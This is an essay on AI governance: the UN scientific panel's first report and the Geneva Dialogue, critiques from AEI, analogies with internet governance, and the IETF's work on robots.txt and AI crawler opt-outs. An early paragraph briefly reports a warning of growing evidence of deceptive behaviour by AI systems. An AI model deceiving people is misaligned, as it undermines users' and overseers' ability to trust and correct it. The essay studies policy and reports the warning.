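The panel published its first report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. It also says that policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it only when it is too late. Bengio went further in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI, and said there was no scientific guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, by themselves or in the hands of malicious users.

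The Dialogue followed on 6 and 7 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings briefing for a group that discusses cooperation on AI, gives the fullest account. All 193 member states had a seat. The US sent a White House adviser, who talked about adoption and economic growth. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a pledge on child safety and asked for every AI data centre to run on renewable energy by 2030. The meeting ended with a non-binding call for what Xinhua described as an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance (*Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system*, 2026).

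Most participants in the Brookings discussion saw this as incomplete but encouraging. Several thought the report had moved the UN beyond its usual focus on helping poorer countries build skills, towards safety and security. More than one saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, but others found the talk abstract.

### AEI's four objections

AEI had predicted much of this. Its *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) raised four objections to the two bodies the month after they launched. The article is AEI commentary, and its claims can't be attributed to Tews.

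AEI's first objection was that institutions that need consensus can't keep up with a technology that changes this fast, and would probably cope even worse with a sudden crisis. The panel has partly answered this by reporting every year, and it can publish short briefs in between, while the IPCC takes six to seven years over an assessment. But governments still have to make decisions, and AEI's objection seems right about that step. According to the panel's own report, the software tasks AI agents can handle double in size every four to seven months. If that continued from July 2026, agents would handle tasks roughly 4 to 13 times as large by the earliest date for the review, and 12 to 76 times as large by the latest.

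AEI also objected that the UN cannot enforce its resolutions, so they would be worthless if the US or China pulled out. This is true, and the US has been hostile from the start. It spoke out against the idea at the Security Council the day before the Dialogue's launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. But the objection applies equally to Tews's alternative, because nobody can enforce guidance from engineers either, and a country could ignore it as easily as a UN summary.

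The third worry was funding. The resolution directs the UN to support both bodies from existing resources and invites donations, including from companies. The panel still delivered its report. The remaining risk is to its independence, because four of its 40 experts work mainly for large US technology firms.

AEI's last objection, and I think its best, was that the UN had mixed research on making AI safe with the separate aim of sharing AI's benefits in line with the UN's development goals. The consultations before Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, showed this split, with governments ranking capacity building first and most other groups ranking safety first.

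The UN's defenders reply that the second aim is why most countries attended. The AEI article itself cites World Economic Forum figures that 118 countries belong to none of the significant international AI initiatives and only seven, all developed, belong to every one. Oweke explains that many governments have spent years trying to correct tax and debt arrangements they had little part in designing, and that they would rather help shape AI governance from the start. According to Common Dreams, Guterres made a related argument in New Delhi, saying that no nation could fully grasp AI's implications alone.

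Having a seat does not guarantee influence. Someone in Geneva asked Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, how the UN could offer the Global South more than a performative seat. She began by conceding that the UN is "always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). The defenders still have the stronger argument here, because AEI concedes that imperfect cooperation is better than none, and neither AEI nor Tews has named another place where those 118 countries could take part.

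### How far AI resembles the internet

Tews's comparison depends on why internet governance worked without an enforcer. The root zone is the clearest example. If a country set up its own version and gave .com names to different owners, its people would reach the wrong websites and its businesses would lose customers abroad. Almost no country does this, because it would be the first to suffer. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which everyone gains from following the same rule as long as the others do.

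AI has no central record that everyone must share. A company that skips a month of safety tests saves a month, and its model works just as well for its customers. If the model helps someone attack a foreign power grid, the people who lose their electricity had no say in skipping the tests and may live in a country that has joined no AI agreement. Economists call that harm an externality. Voluntary guidance is much weaker here because the company that follows it bears the burden while strangers get most of the benefit.

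The internet also has problems of this second kind, and its voluntary bodies have handled them much less well. In 2000 the IETF recommended that network operators block traffic with forged sender addresses, which attackers use to flood their victims. Blocking it mainly protects other people's networks, and more than 25 years later many operators still don't do it. This is probably a better guide to how voluntary rules on dangerous AI would fare than anything in ICANN's history.

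Joseph Nye argued in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014) that no single system governs the internet. Names and numbers have strong shared institutions, while crime and espionage have a loose collection of weaker ones. His argument offers some support to people who want a similar patchwork for AI. One speaker at the Brookings discussion compared the UN's role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating bodies that already exist.

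Milton Mueller, a founder of the Internet Governance Project and a long-standing critic of state control over ICANN, is more sceptical. In *It's Just Distributed Computing* (2025), he argues that AI is a set of applications built from chips, networks, data and software, so governing "AI" as such would mean governing computing in general. This supports Tews's advice to regulate outcomes but undermines her analogy with internet governance, because it leaves nothing for an AI version of ICANN to coordinate.

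Michael Vermeer of RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (2024). He thought the internet was a reasonable model for governing AI that poses little risk of serious harm, but that nuclear technology was a closer match for systems that could do broad damage and need scarce physical resources to build. The choice of analogy therefore depends on how dangerous one expects AI to be, and someone who takes Bengio's warning seriously would not choose the internet. Tews's choice of the internet is consistent with what she told Forcepoint, that the "fear mongering" was unnecessary because most of the technology had not yet been applied.

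Parts of AI do resemble the root zone. Agents from different companies will need common ways to identify themselves and exchange messages, and countries that define an AI "incident" differently can't pool their records. Engineers could settle much of this the way they settled the internet's protocols. But participants in the Brookings discussion thought the US and China might adopt different standards for agents.

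Computing power is the closest thing AI has to the internet's root zone. According to the UN panel's report, about 75 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the US and 15 percent is in China. In June 2026 Washington held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. Tanner and colleagues report that many of the countries in Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, now want reassurance that they will keep access to American models. China is offering an alternative, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed up. Washington answered similar complaints about the root zone by giving up its contract with ICANN. It has no comparable contract to give up for AI, because its control comes from chips and models that American companies own and that it regards as a national security matter.

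## Voluntary rules for AI web crawlers and online safety

Tews gave Forcepoint only one concrete example of internet-style guidance for AI, the IETF's work on web crawlers, which are programs that visit websites and copy their pages. She went on to say that AI agents ignore the guidance websites already give them, which makes the example an odd choice. It is still useful, because researchers have measured how well the existing voluntary rule works, and engineers have spent nearly two years trying to write a better one.

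### What robots.txt does

Website owners have used robots.txt since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to stay away from. Tews described it as white text on a page that visitors can't see. It is actually a separate file, which anyone can read by adding /robots.txt to a site's address. A newspaper that wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data, and to keep all crawlers away from its drafts, could write this:

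```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for collecting training data, and the slash stands for the whole site. The asterisk covers every crawler the file doesn't name.

A crawler that obeys this file downloads it first and looks for its own name. GPTBot would find its name and copy none of the site's pages. Google's search crawler would not find its name, so it would follow the second group of rules, skip the drafts and copy the rest.

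A crawler that never opens robots.txt, or gives a false name, still gets the newspaper's pages, because the server sends a page to whoever requests it without checking the request against the file. To keep a crawler out, the newspaper would need a password or software that recognises and refuses bots.

The file also covers only whether a crawler may fetch a page, not what its operator does with the copy. If the newspaper wants to appear in search results but not in training data, it has to find out which companies use separate crawlers for the two and list each crawler by name. Popular sites name AI crawlers far more often than others do. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) reports that almost 21% of the top 1,000 sites had rules for GPTBot in July 2025. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha and colleagues) examined 582,281 robots.txt files collected in April 2024 and found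 that only about 7% named any of 18 AI-related bots.

### The IETF's AI Preferences group

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in early 2025 to let site owners state how they want their content used. The August 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories. "train-ai" means using content to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. "search" means using content in a service that mainly sends people to the original page, and it excludes AI-written summaries. The newspaper would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If it also sent a conflicting preference some other way, the stricter one would apply.

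Keller and Thomson acknowledge that none of this ensures that anyone follows the preferences. They also note that the group has not yet reached consensus on the categories.

The group has struggled to reach agreement. According to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, it moved its deadline from August 2025 to August 2026 and has missed that one too. The hardest dispute is about uses other than training, such as a chatbot reading a newspaper's story to answer a question. According to Open Future (2026), the think tank where Keller works, the two sides could not reconcile their positions on a broad category for such uses. In November 2025, after the group failed to approve its drafts, the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) described it as "back to square one". By March 2026 the group had removed many of the disputed terms and was aiming for a "Minimum Viable Product", according to IETF minutes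 (2026). Some members also worried that sites refusing AI training would drop out of search results.

A third category, for content used in AI answers, has since come back into the discussion, according to the Japanese explainer *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (AI観測ラボ, 2026). *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the group has mostly agreed on what "search" means and is close to agreeing on "AI training", but is still arguing about the rest.

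Digital rights advocates worry instead about too many restrictions on crawlers. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Noble (2026) defends automated access to public pages as a central benefit of an open internet. Journalists and researchers also use crawlers, so a newspaper that blocks every bot to keep out AI companies blocks them too.

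At the end of October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a proposal by Kelley, an Anthropic employee, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A site owner would put a special name in the "User-agent" line that stands for AI training instead of a particular crawler. Many existing crawlers could read it without new software, and site owners could stop updating their lists of bots.

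The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 such drafts from individuals each year. Cooper thinks it may still become the standard in practice, because all four companies have promised to support it by 2027. They will apply it differently, however. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's opt-out will also cover "grounding", in which Gemini bases an answer on pages it retrieves. Microsoft will stop honouring two older opt-out tags on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch.

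### Do AI crawlers obey?

Tews said that agents are now "just brute forcing right through that". The evidence supports her on bots that fetch pages to answer a chatbot user's question, but it is more mixed on the large companies' other crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt. Another study it cites found moderate compliance and attributed some violations to bots using false names.

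Cui and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a page-fetching bot. They disallowed some addresses in robots.txt on their own web server, and OpenAI's ChatGPT-User fetched them anyway, although OpenAI's documentation said at the time that the bot would comply. Cui and colleagues also checked whether language models could reproduce sentences from sites that had refused AI bots. Closed models had memorised 382 of 2,622 sentences, and open models had memorised 93. This is weaker evidence of non-compliance, because a company may have copied the text before the owner objected, or found it on another site.

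The most widely quoted figures come from TollBit, which compares bots' requests with the rules of the sites they visit. TollBit sells licensing and bot monitoring to publishers, so it gains if people think robots.txt is failing. Its *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed the file in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. According to Digiday, the share was 30% by the fourth quarter.

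PPC Land (2026) reports that TollBit found about 15% of AI page fetchers reached disallowed addresses on European sites in the first half of 2026. This figure counts bots of one type in one region, whereas the older ones count requests, so the drop doesn't show that noncompliance halved. ChatGPT-User and two other bots each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

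Some AI companies now openly exempt user-triggered requests from robots.txt. In December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would comply, and its documentation now says robots.txt may not apply when a person started the request. Perplexity takes the same position and Google a similar one, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect the file. The exception has some justification, since a web browser doesn't consult robots.txt when someone clicks a link. But that person sees the site's advertisements, and someone who reads a chatbot's summary usually doesn't. User-triggered crawling also grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026).

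Some operators go further and disguise their crawlers. *terms.txt* (2026) cites an August 2025 finding by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, that Perplexity was using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its crawler.

These results suggest that voluntary guidance works best when a company has publicly promised to follow it and gives up little by doing so. A training crawler can skip one newspaper and still collect text from millions of other sites, but a chatbot that skips it may fail a customer who is waiting for an answer, while a competitor that ignores the newspaper's request can provide one. *Get In, Decide, Prove* also cites research showing that bots obey stricter instructions less often, which fits this explanation.

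### Should rights holders forget the past?

Tews guessed that AI companies had already taken about 99% of existing material. She told a lawyer that she would make a plan for work produced from 2026 onwards and "just forget about everything that's pre2025".

This advice is sensible for robots.txt, because a new line in the file can't remove an article from an already trained model, but it concedes too much about rights. In September 2025, shortly before the interview, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated copies of their books. That case was about downloaded books, not crawled websites, but it shows that past copying can still be worth suing over. Old articles also keep their value because chatbots can fetch them each time they answer a question, and future models will need training data.

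### What could back the rules up

Contracts are the mildest way to back voluntary rules. Keller and Thomson note that a legal agreement would normally override a stated preference, so the newspaper could refuse all crawlers and then sell permission to the companies that want its archive. But PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton that found news publishers lost roughly 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks of blocking AI crawlers.

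American courts have given robots.txt little force on its own. In late 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI, by ignoring the file, had broken the law against circumventing access controls. He compared robots.txt to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Ziff Davis could still sue over the copying itself.

The law plays a larger role in Europe. EU copyright law lets companies mine online text commercially unless the owner has opted out, for instance in machine-readable form, so a line in a text file can have legal consequences. Most of the largest American and European model developers have also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and Cooper says signatories commit to following machine-readable preferences. She adds that drafting the code helped prompt the IETF's project. Tews would start with guidance, but here the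 law came first, and the engineers are partly supplying its details.

A site can also block the bots. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested blockers that filter traffic before it reaches a site and found that they protect better than robots.txt, though imperfectly. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-directed agents from pages with advertisements on domains that newly join its network. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its default settings may matter more than anything the IETF publishes. Tews might prefer this private enforcement to a regulator, but it gives one company a lot of control over who can read the web.

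Small institutions have the most to gain from some kind of enforcement. The Engelberg Center at New York University surveyed organisations with online collections and found that many noticed the growth in bot traffic only when it knocked their collections offline, and that robots.txt was not an effective defence.

### Who writes the rules?

Anyone can join the AI Preferences group by joining its mailing list, and both publishers and AI companies take part. The vocabulary's two editors come from Open Future and from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. According to Cooper, people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have been active, while OpenAI has contributed very little.

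Taking part fully is expensive, though. Between March 2025 and April 2026, members met in Bangkok, London, Madrid, Zurich and Toronto, among other places. People can join remotely, but a local newspaper would still have to pay someone to follow a long debate over how to define "search".

Nanjira Sambuli, a technology policy researcher, made this objection about AI bodies in general in Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021). She wrote that organisers tend to invite the biggest technology companies and large international NGOs, and that smaller groups lack the time and money to attend. Companies sometimes fund the governments and civil society groups they are supposed to be debating. And if a forum can't enforce its decisions, powerful participants can make the important decisions elsewhere.

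The October announcement looks a lot like that last problem. Four companies promised to deploy a mechanism the group had not yet considered. The mechanism covers training but offers no separate choice about search, even though Google and Microsoft control almost the entire search market. In the companies' defence, Kelley's proposal uses the group's own definition of training, and it would give publishers something usable after nearly two years without a standard. Sambuli also cites the internet's engineers as an example of the model working well on narrow, technical tasks. Defining "search" is less narrow than it sounds, because the definition affects which uses publishers can refuse or charge for.

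The Digital Trust and Safety Partnership is a poorer test of whether industry and civil society make better rules together. Tews interviewed two of its leaders, David Sullivan and Farzaneh Badiei, in April 2026. AEI's *Trust and Safety in a Fragmented Digital World* (2026) describes it as an industry consortium that develops best practices for protecting human rights in digital services. Badiei also founded Digital Medusa, which promotes sound digital governance, but having her on the staff does not give civil society a vote. The partnership is better evidence that companies can agree among themselves. However, according to AEI's notes for the episode, companies adopting their own standards could fragment the digital world further. The notes leave open which international bodies should deal with the problem.

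The best reply to Sambuli's objection comes from Mueller's keynote, published by the Internet Governance Project (2024). He said governments are among the main sources of censorship, cybercrime and espionage, and giving them more power often means taking it from business and civil society. He also stressed that governing technical systems takes expertise that many people lack. Officials often lack it too, and the internet providers and engineers who have it mostly work outside government. Companies could still influence a government regulator, since large companies also lobby legislatures, as Tews did for Verisign.

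But Mueller thinks the multistakeholder label hides the question of who decides, and that inviting many people to a meeting doesn't answer it. In the AI Preferences group, publishers can help block a definition they dislike, but they can't stop four companies from deploying their own opt-out. They also can't make a chatbot's operator obey the opt-out unless they have a contract or law they can enforce in court.
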